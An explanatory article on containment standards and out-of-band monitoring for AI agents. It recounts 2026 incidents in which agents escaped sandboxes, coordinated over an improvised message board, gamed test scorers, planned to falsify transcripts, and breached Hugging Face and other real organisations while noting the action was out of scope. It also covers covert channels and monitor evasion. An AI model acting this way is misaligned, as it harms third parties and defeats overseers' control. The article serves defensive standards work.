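# Containment Standards and Out-of-Band Monitoring for Populations of AI Agents

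## What do containment and out-of-band monitoring mean for AI agents?

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach or change, enforced whether or not the agent cooperates. Out-of-band monitoring means watching agents through sensors, channels and accounts that the agents cannot reach or alter. Both ideas go back to work on shared computers and telephone networks, much of it from the 1970s, and that work already shows their strengths and limits.

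Developers now run agents in large numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its main internal platform for research and engineering, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This is Anthropic's own count, and it may leave out other agents at the company, since Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the platform only as the most-used one. Many agents running at the same time under one operator, or on shared infrastructure, make up an agent population, whether or not anyone intends them to interact. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026 had no authorised way of communicating with one another, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need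 to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

### One agent, one bug

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives fixing a broken export button as a typical task for a new employee. A language model cannot do this alone, because it only takes in and produces text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools, files and accounts and carries out the actions that the model's text requests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the result as a loop. The model plans a step, the harness acts on it, the model observes the outcome, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. The report does not count a system without this loop as an agent. It also uses a separate word, "scaffold", for the software that supplies the tools, whereas Homeland Security Newswire uses "harness" for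 all of it. The broader sense is more useful for discussing what an agent can reach.

In the repair, the model first requests the source file for the export page, and the harness opens the file and returns its text. The model proposes a change and requests a test run. The test fails because a software library is missing, so the harness downloads it. The model looks up a page of documentation. Finally, the harness logs in to the company's code store and submits the fix. Almost every step uses something outside the model.

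| Step in the repair | What it touches | How the effect can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the model | The servers where the model runs, often another company's | Source code and test results leave the machine at every turn of the loop |
| Reading the source code | Files, and any passwords stored among them | The model takes in secrets that the task does not require |
| Running the tests | The machine's processor, memory and disk | The code can do whatever the machine's permissions allow |
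| Downloading a library | A public server | Outside code comes in, and the request itself carries information out |
| Reading documentation | A website | The page may contain instructions that the model then follows |
| Submitting the fix | The code store, through a company account | Other people's machines later run the changed program |

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. For the export button, the operator might copy the source code to a temporary machine that holds no customer data, let the agent work there, and delete the machine afterwards. The technique is old. *Confinement* (Hook, 2007), lecture slides for a university security course, lists sandboxes under isolation, next to virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside a real one).

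A completely sealed sandbox would be useless here, though, because the library has to come in and the fix has to go out. Network traffic that leaves an environment is called egress. An operator can restrict it with an egress allowlist, which names the only permitted destinations, in this case perhaps the model's servers, one library repository and the code store. The allowlist reduces the number of openings but does not close them all.

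### What an agent can do, what it tries to do, and what others see

Alignment concerns whether what an agent tries to do matches what its operator wants. ("Tries" describes a pattern of behaviour and, like "plans" and "reasons" in Reid and colleagues' usage, implies nothing about human-like intent.) Containment concerns what the agent can do, and monitoring concerns how much of its activity other people can see. Suppose the company's customer database is on the same network as the broken export button. Good alignment makes the agent unlikely to open the database. Containment denies the agent's account permission to open it. Monitoring lets somebody find out if the agent opens it, but doesn't prevent the agent from doing so.

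Each of these can fail while the others work. A well-aligned agent may delete the wrong folder, for example, and containment limits the damage. Homeland Security Newswire uses shutdown to distinguish alignment, which concerns whether the agent obeys an instruction to stop, from containment, which removes its access to tools. The instruction does little if the agent can keep using its tools.

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) makes the distinction more exact. McCann works for a software vendor, Mashin, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the scheme is useful without any product. It draws one boundary around everything a system can do and a second around everything its rules and checks cover. Only the overlap works as intended. A capability that no rule covers, such as a web connection that no policy mentions, is a risk. A rule about something the system cannot do is "theater",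 because it adds to the appearance of coverage but prevents nothing. A policy against emailing customers would be an example if the bug-fixing agent had no email tool. The two boundaries diverge because different teams maintain them. With agents, the capability boundary also moves, since each new tool multiplies the sequences of actions a model can put together.

McCann then argues for checking actions one at a time, based on a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as never breaking the operator's policy. A checkpoint avoids this problem because it checks only single requests, and simple software can determine whether a request names a permitted destination.

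However, the question is easier because it is narrower. A checkpoint can establish that the agent is allowed to submit code to the store, but not that the code is harmless. McCann also concedes that a system that perfectly enforces a bad policy still carries out a bad policy. Rice's theorem leaves room for good approximations, and McCann accepts that several imperfect layers can make a system safe enough for many uses. The argument is a reason to put enforced limits underneath alignment and monitoring, but it gives no reason to drop either.

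### The confinement problem

The question of how to confine a program is more than fifty years old. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on private data. If the service does its job badly, the customer has the faulty output as evidence, but will generally see no sign if it passes the data to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to constrain an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak data this way.

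Lampson's examples range from obvious to obscure. The service can write the data to a file that its owner can open, or send its owner a message. It can encode information in the bill for its work, which the owner has to see. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program can read a signal from the changes in speed. Lampson sorted the routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. Later writers usually include hidden uses of storage under "covert channel" as well.

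Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop every leak, but Lampson rejected this total isolation as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. His replacement, transitivity, allows a confined program to call another program if that program is trusted or also confined. For the bill and the covert channels, he also required the customer to determine in advance what goes into them and the supervisor (the core of the operating system) to enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. He admitted that enforcement could take considerable resources. A customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

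The rules apply to agents with little change. Under transitivity, the bug-fixing agent's limits must also apply to the library it downloads and to any other agent it calls on for help. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next, which rules out an agent that saves notes for its next run. The finished fix, like the bill, is a legitimate channel, and it can carry a lot of information. A population of agents has more channels, because agents that share a machine, a disk or an online service can affect what the others observe there.

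Lampson considered only how to keep a customer's information from getting out, but an agent's operator must also prevent unwanted changes, such as a deleted database. A channel that leaks a few bits an hour would be intolerable for military secrets but may matter little to an operator who mainly fears damage, although it could eventually leak a short password, which fits into a few dozen bits.

Lampson wrote that in any system of even moderate complexity, "There is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel". This is his most awkward finding for anyone drafting a containment standard, because a standard can require operators to close or narrow known channels, but compliance doesn't guarantee that no others exist.

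### The reference monitor

The US Air Force had meanwhile run into a related problem. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so an attacker might be a legitimate user who was allowed to run programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report, pointed out that existing defences put a barrier around the computer and its users but did little about an attacker already inside. An agent that can write and run code in its sandbox is in much the same position as that user.

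The panel's proposal was the reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of authorised uses. The list can take the form of a table, with users and programs down the side, resources along the top, and the permitted operations, such as read or write, in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

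- It must always be invoked. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be tamperproof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system was running, even when the operating system was acting for a user. The check was therefore not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the checker either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and several teams of testers had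 already broken through its protections.

The same inspection works on an agent. Suppose the harness checks each requested action against a list of permitted ones. If a program the agent has written can open a network connection without going through the harness, the check is not always invoked. If the agent can edit the file containing the list, the check is not tamperproof. If the checker is itself a large language model, nobody can test it completely, however well it performs on average. This third failing is the hardest to fix, because a short list of rules is not enough to judge whether a change to a program is harmful. An operator can use a small, fixed mechanism to limit what the agent can reach and treat the checker's verdicts as extra monitoring, not as containment.

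A reference monitor also does little about Lampson's covert channels. It governs resources that a program has to request, and a program doesn't need permission to keep a processor busy. Anderson didn't think mock attacks could fill such gaps either. He argued in the report that when testers fail to break into a system, its security is still unknown.

### In-band and out-of-band

The term "out-of-band" comes from telephone engineering. Long-distance networks once sent their control signals as tones over the same line that carried the conversation, which engineers call in-band signalling. Callers who built a device to produce the right tones could operate the network and avoid the charges. In the 1970s, telephone companies began moving the control signals to separate channels that callers could not reach. Network administrators similarly use "out-of-band management" to mean reaching a router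 or server through a dedicated connection, which still works when the main network has failed or an intruder controls it.

An agent's "band" is everything it can reach: the sandbox, its files, its accounts and the network it uses. A log file in the sandbox is in the band, and so is an alert system whose password the agent can read. A recorder that sits on network equipment outside the sandbox and reports through its own account is outside the band. Monitoring is in-system when the monitored agents can reach its sensors, logs or alerts, or when it relies on records the agents write.

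The telephone comparison needs some care when monitoring relies on agents' own records. A separate channel protects a message in transit but does not make it true. If the harness copies the model's account of its own work to a remote server, the agent cannot delete the copy, but the model still wrote the text. A recorder that counts network connections does not depend on that text, but because it is so far from the agent, it usually shows less of what the agent is doing.

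### Guidance, standards and laws

Documents that call for these measures can differ greatly in force depending on their type. Guidance is advice that nobody has to follow. For example, an Australian government department funded and published the report by Reid and colleagues, with a disclaimer that publication does not commit the government to any particular course of action.

A standard is a published set of requirements specific enough for someone to check whether a system meets them. Computer security has had such documents for decades. Schafer, in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, recalls how the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating trusted computer systems went through drafts with differently coloured covers, from powder blue in May 1982 to orange in August 1983. The criteria then became an official department standard, which many people knew as the Orange Book.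 A standard has no general legal force of its own, but it binds organisations that adopt it or whose customers or contracts require it.

A law binds everyone within its scope, and a state can enforce it with penalties. Legislators often leave the technical detail to a standard and require compliance with it. For the bug-fixing agent, "limit the agent's network access" would be guidance. A containment standard might instead require that all outbound traffic be checked against an allowlist stored outside the sandbox, and that any attempt to reach an address not on the list fail and raise an alert within one minute. An inspector with access to the sandbox could test this in an afternoon. A law could then require every developer above a certain size to pass the inspection. If the law only required developers to contain agents "adequately", without citing a standard, the developer, and later perhaps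 a court, would have to decide what "adequately" means.

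## What went wrong when agents left their test environments in 2026?

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted on real computer systems unrelated to their assigned tasks. Most cases happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer or outside tester gives a model hacking tasks to find out how much damage it could do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had a case. In the largest and best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

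### The environment and the test

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, each agent worked in its own sandbox. Many of the sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended most agents to have no contact with one another. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI ran Artifactory, a commercial program that stores packages, inside its research network. When an agent asked for a package, Artifactory could fetch it from the internet. Many agents shared a single Artifactory login.

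This is much like the allowlist in the export-button example, with a package store as a permitted destination. But the store could reach the internet, so the agents' isolation depended on the store doing nothing for them except delivering packages. Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, OpenAI would have had to confine the store as tightly as the agents or have good reason to trust it. The store's software had several flaws that were unknown at the time.

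The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the most its models could do. For 198 of the tasks, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer.

### May to 7 July: warnings and a partial fix

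The first signs appeared in training runs, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to get out through the package store, but it left a file behind. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. From the next day on, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. They did not need to exploit a software flaw, because the shared login already let them write to the store.

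By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw both an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access.

On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual probing of the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and OpenAI does not explain why.

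The run continued for another week. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the store, which stopped working. Responders who investigated the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and other evidence of an administrator-level break-in. They took the store offline, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the known flaw. A rebuilt store went into service on 6 July, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

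According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response. Yet one OpenAI team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. Either this decisive information did not reach the people who decided on the restart, or they did not grasp what it meant.

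The fix also left two problems in place. Agents that were supposed to be separate still shared a store that could reach the internet. Erasing the board did not undo the training of the research model that later led the attack. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the board and the internet connection were available, and found afterwards that training had rewarded some of this behaviour, including the use of improvised channels between agents.

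### 8 to 21 July: the intrusion and its discovery

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt package store came online. By that evening they had a new message board. On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then went around them through the package store. Agents also took over a test application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI.

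On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and it posted them on the board. Early on 11 July agents extracted secrets from a Hugging Face production server, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on one. Within 13 hours they had gone from a single compromised server process to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

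Hugging Face detected the attack without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses language models to sort through security data. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, when it still did not know which model was behind it. The company's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

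OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's agents were still active in its research network at the time. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity around the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and had gained administrator control of a cluster.

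On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, which linked the two incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July and added a week later that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

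OpenAI states that the activity behind the 19 July alert was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The company therefore caught the agents because they also attacked its own network. Otherwise, the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face tracing the break-in back to its source.

### What the outside investigators found

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack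 on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of those involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

So only a small minority of the agents joined the attack, though OpenAI withheld the exact number launched. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part.

The board began when one agent asked for help with a task it had judged impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget took over the first agent's notes and began sending out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this second agent. The agents adopted conventions such as "hold"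 and "stop" to avoid disrupting one another, but they still got in each other's way. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks. However, some had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They set out to deceive this scorer, and some researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so submitting the computed flags would have earned full marks and the attack gained the agents nothing.

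In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their reading fits the sequence of events better, since most of the agents already had the answers. If that reading is right, guarding the answers more closely would not have removed the reason for the attack.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope but went ahead anyway, typically because they thought the results would help the group. In an excerpt OpenAI published, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized".

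The attack also lost most of its force by chance. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs but could not identify it. By the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, activity had already dropped sharply.

Wijk and colleagues state most of the limits of these findings. Their remit ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of their data dates from 7 July or later. The remit excluded OpenAI's own detection and response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

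The records are also incomplete. The investigators worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and used this to estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing some actions, and an unknown share broke off early.

A more serious problem is that AI did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too much for the three investigators to read in six days. They gave the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they could check only part of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators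 could not rule out that it had lied to them.

The figure of about 1,200 agents depends little on an AI's judgement, because a simple text search for traces of the board picked out 1,196 transcripts. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on a judgement about what counted as taking part, and statements about motive are less certain still.

### Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's production systems. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation.

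All three incidents began in a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* explains that the cause was a configuration error. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but the environment had a live internet connection. In one case, according to Raftari's *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), the fictional target had the same name as a real organisation, and the model treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In another, an internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

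Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates them to between April and July. The website The State of AI, citing Anthropic's post, reports that Anthropic informed the organisations on 27 July and that the two it reached had not detected anything themselves.

The review of 141,006 runs also missed a case. Raftari, drawing on Reuters, reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. The incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only when it examined sessions that the first review had left out.

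Google's case also took place at Irregular. During an evaluation in May, its Gemini model entered the systems of three real organisations with passwords that it had guessed or found in public. The environment was supposed to be closed but had an unintended internet connection. Google said that the model stopped in all three instances and that the organisations had been notified. Because the model stopped only after gaining unauthorised access, this limited the damage but did not prevent the breach. Google reportedly did not disclose the case at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no harm, and it became public only in September. The evidence is much more limited than for OpenAI, since Raftari, the preprint's sole author, had press reports and company statements but no technical report from Google.

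### The AI Security Institute

AISI gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with an open connection and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran two hacking challenges 122 times in total, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope, aimed at real people and organisations.

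Seven models took part, but 17 of the 19 actions came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports. The other two came from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent behaved in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards the maintainer of a software project. The maintainer rejected the agent's code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

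AISI said the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI also acknowledged that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

AISI noticed much sooner than the companies had. Its general network monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

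### Kinds of failure and delays

| Case | Intended boundary | Kind of failure | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to 6 July | No internet access, no contact between agents | Flaws in a shared service; warnings not acted on | An internal team in late May, a monitoring tool on 27 June, responders after the outage | 54 days from the first note to taking the store offline |
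| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 8 to 20 July | The same, after a partial fix | New flaws in the same service | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | About 2 days from the break-in until Hugging Face cut off access; 11 days from renewed internet access until OpenAI's alert |
| Anthropic, three cases, April to July | An offline simulation | Misconfiguration at a contractor | Anthropic, in a review after OpenAI's disclosure | Roughly 3 to 4 months for the earliest case; a fourth, from January, took over 7 months to become public |
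| Google, May | A closed test environment | Unintended internet connection at a contractor | Unclear | 2 to 3 months until a notification in late July that Irregular described |
| AISI, 25 to 28 July | The intended scope of the task | Internet access left on by design | AISI's network monitoring | Up to 3 days, then about an hour to contain |

The word "escape", which press coverage often applied to all of these cases, fits only OpenAI's well. In that case, a boundary existed and stopped some attempts, but the agents found flaws in a service they had permission to use. Repairing the known flaw stopped them for less than two days. An inspector who visited on 7 July with a list of known weaknesses might well have approved the rebuilt store.

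At Irregular, the agents had no boundary to break through, although people believed there was one and wrote the models' instructions on that assumption. This is the easiest kind of failure to prevent, because a tester can try to reach an outside address from within the sandbox before each run. Stronger sandbox software would not have helped if someone had configured it to allow the connection.

The AISI case is hard to call a containment failure, because the institute had chosen to have very little containment. It relied instead on the agents' own interpretation of what the task allowed, which is a matter of alignment. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes interpreted the task's limits too loosely or ignored them.

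OpenAI's missed warnings were a different kind of failure. Monitoring worked on 27 June, when the alert reached people who correctly identified the source. The break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks later. Stopping the run and keeping it stopped would probably have prevented the attack, and more sensors could not have made up for the failure to do so.

Organizations with stronger boundaries did not consistently notice incidents sooner. AISI had the loosest boundary but was among the quickest to notice, apparently because somebody was watching network traffic while the tests ran. Anthropic found its cases in old records after a competitor's announcement prompted it to look. This evidence is only suggestive because there are so few cases, and AISI's staff may have been more alert than usual because its incident came in the week after OpenAI's disclosure.

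### The reply that these were tests

The companies' main defence is that ordinary deployments differ from these tests. OpenAI points out that the agents ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that its customers' agents have, and that the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype not intended for release. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the harness and instructions from its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than one per cent of its earlier level. The automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each run that OpenAI tested. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this but also think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

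This is a good reason not to read the incidents as a forecast of what a customer's coding agent will do, but it is weaker as reassurance. The figures come from OpenAI's own early experiments, and "can fall" describes a favourable result that isn't guaranteed. Even a hundredfold reduction may be too little when thousands of agents share what they find. As a rough illustration, one per cent of the 700 attackers would be seven agents, and it took only one to find the Hugging Face credentials and post them for all the others.

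The agents that first probed the package store and left notes there in May were trying to fill in a spreadsheet and find a data file, so the missing hacking filters do not explain how the trouble began. Ordinary deployments also carry a risk that tests are meant to avoid, since a working agent often has internet access and company accounts that a test agent is supposed to lack.

Hugging Face found the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published its account before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful models, which is hard to reconcile with this order of events.

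Developers and institutes will also keep testing models with their safeguards off, to learn what a model could do if somebody removed them. In such a test, containment cannot rely on the model's training or filters. OpenAI's defence explains why its agents tried to get out, but the sandbox was meant to contain them if they tried.

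## What would a containment standard require?

A containment standard has to allow for agents that look for a way out, because they may test a boundary more thoroughly than the staff who set it up. A good starting point is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published jointly on 16 October 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because an executive order prescribes the term.

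The practices are voluntary, and two of the central ones apply only "where possible". The document is therefore guidance, but it contains most of the parts of a standard.

### Ten practices in five stages

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
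| Respond | 5. Collecting evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public |

Most of the material on containment is in practice 1, which has ten items. Eight cite an entry in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, so security staff will recognise much of the list. The only item that cites no earlier guidance covers the instructions an operator gives an agent.

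Item 1.8 gives the premise behind the rest, that operators should build their controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". In ordinary computer security, an obscure flaw in an internal service can seem a tolerable risk because few attackers ever reach the service. Agents in a sandbox can already reach it, and thousands of them may be looking for flaws. OpenAI's rebuilt package store kept its agents off the internet for less than two days. On this premise, an operator has to ask what an agent could reach after a barrier fails, as well as whether the barrier has known flaws.

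### What counts as an incident

The agencies define an SI control incident as significant uninstructed action by one or more agents that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be implicit, and the action does not have to affect anyone outside the operator. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

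In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source. The attack on Hugging Face was both. But an agent can cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment.

The threshold is lower than for the older term "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) uses that term for cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The OpenAI agent's failed attempt to get out on 8 May would not qualify as loss of control, but it looks like a near-miss under the agencies' definition. The message board that followed was probably already a control incident, two months before the attack.

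The number of incidents depends on what counts as "significant", and the agencies leave severity scores to future work. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised agent actions between July and October. His own tally of incidents is over 80.

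"Uninstructed" is also hard to apply to Anthropic's cases at Irregular, because the operator had told the models to attack a target and they attacked the wrong one. The agencies would probably count these cases as control incidents, since their examples include exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error.

### Does prompt injection belong in the definition?

In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, because an adversary directed them, and so do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. The Mitiga executive calls this a blind spot for organisations that agents might harm. His objection deserves an answer, although his company has a commercial interest in a broader definition.

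The exclusion makes counts more useful, because a combined total would hide how often agents depart from their tasks without an attacker. It also helps operators find the right remedy, since an injection requires them to filter what the agent reads and find the attacker, while an uninstructed action requires them to examine the model's training and its environment. NIST may also separate the two problems when it revises its general incident guide. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

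But responders seldom know the cause when an alert arrives. The definition also becomes unclear when agents instruct one another. At OpenAI, one agent sent out hundreds of assignments. If that agent counts as an "adversarial source", the agents that carried out the assignments were acting on its instructions, and the definition excludes much of the year's largest incident. The agencies can hardly have intended this, since they warn elsewhere against unauthorised coordination between agents.

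The definition can keep the exclusion for statistical purposes, with a clause stating that messages from an operator's other agents do not count as adversarial instructions. The containment requirements should not depend on the cause, because a gateway that blocks requests to forbidden destinations works the same way whether a request began with a web page, another agent or the model's own plan.

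### A written boundary and scope

Operators should give each agent instructions that state the scope of its task and any restrictions. They should also define its intended security boundary, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes. For the export-button agent, half a page would be enough to state that it may read one code repository, run tests on one temporary machine, fetch libraries from one source, submit one change for review, and do nothing else. Without such a document, staff cannot configure the network correctly or say afterwards whether an action was a breach. AISI's agents, for example, had no explicit list of what was off limits.

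Instructions alone can't contain an agent, because they work only if the model follows them. Many of OpenAI's agents noted that they were out of scope and carried on. The written boundary is more useful as a specification for limits that the operator enforces. At Irregular, the instructions described an offline simulation, but the network had a live connection. An operator could make this kind of mismatch less likely by generating the instructions and the network settings from the same record.

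### Isolated, single-use environments

The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. In practice, the operator runs each job on a fresh machine and destroys the machine afterwards, which prevents one run from leaving files, accounts or altered software for the next. The agencies also recommend that agents communicate with each other only through intended channels.

Giving agents fresh machines would have done little by itself at OpenAI, because agents left their notes in the package store, outside any sandbox. Fresh machines are also harder to require for long tasks, because an agent that works for several days has to save its progress somewhere. A standard could permit this if the operator lists what the agent may save, keeps the saved data separate from other tasks and deletes it when the task ends.

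### Outbound traffic denied by default

Practice 1 calls for a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for any remaining network access. Blocking every unlisted destination is useful mainly because it makes mistakes visible. If someone forgets to add a destination, the agent cannot finish its work and somebody investigates. When connections are open by default, nobody complains if someone forgets to close one, and the open connections at Irregular went unnoticed.

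The gateway has to be the only way out, for the same reason that Anderson's reference monitor must always be invoked. The list should also distinguish between downloading and publishing. According to TechRadar, the victims include a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious package from PyPI, a public library of Python software. An agent that writes Python code may well need to download from such a library but rarely needs to publish anything there.

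### Shared services inside the boundary

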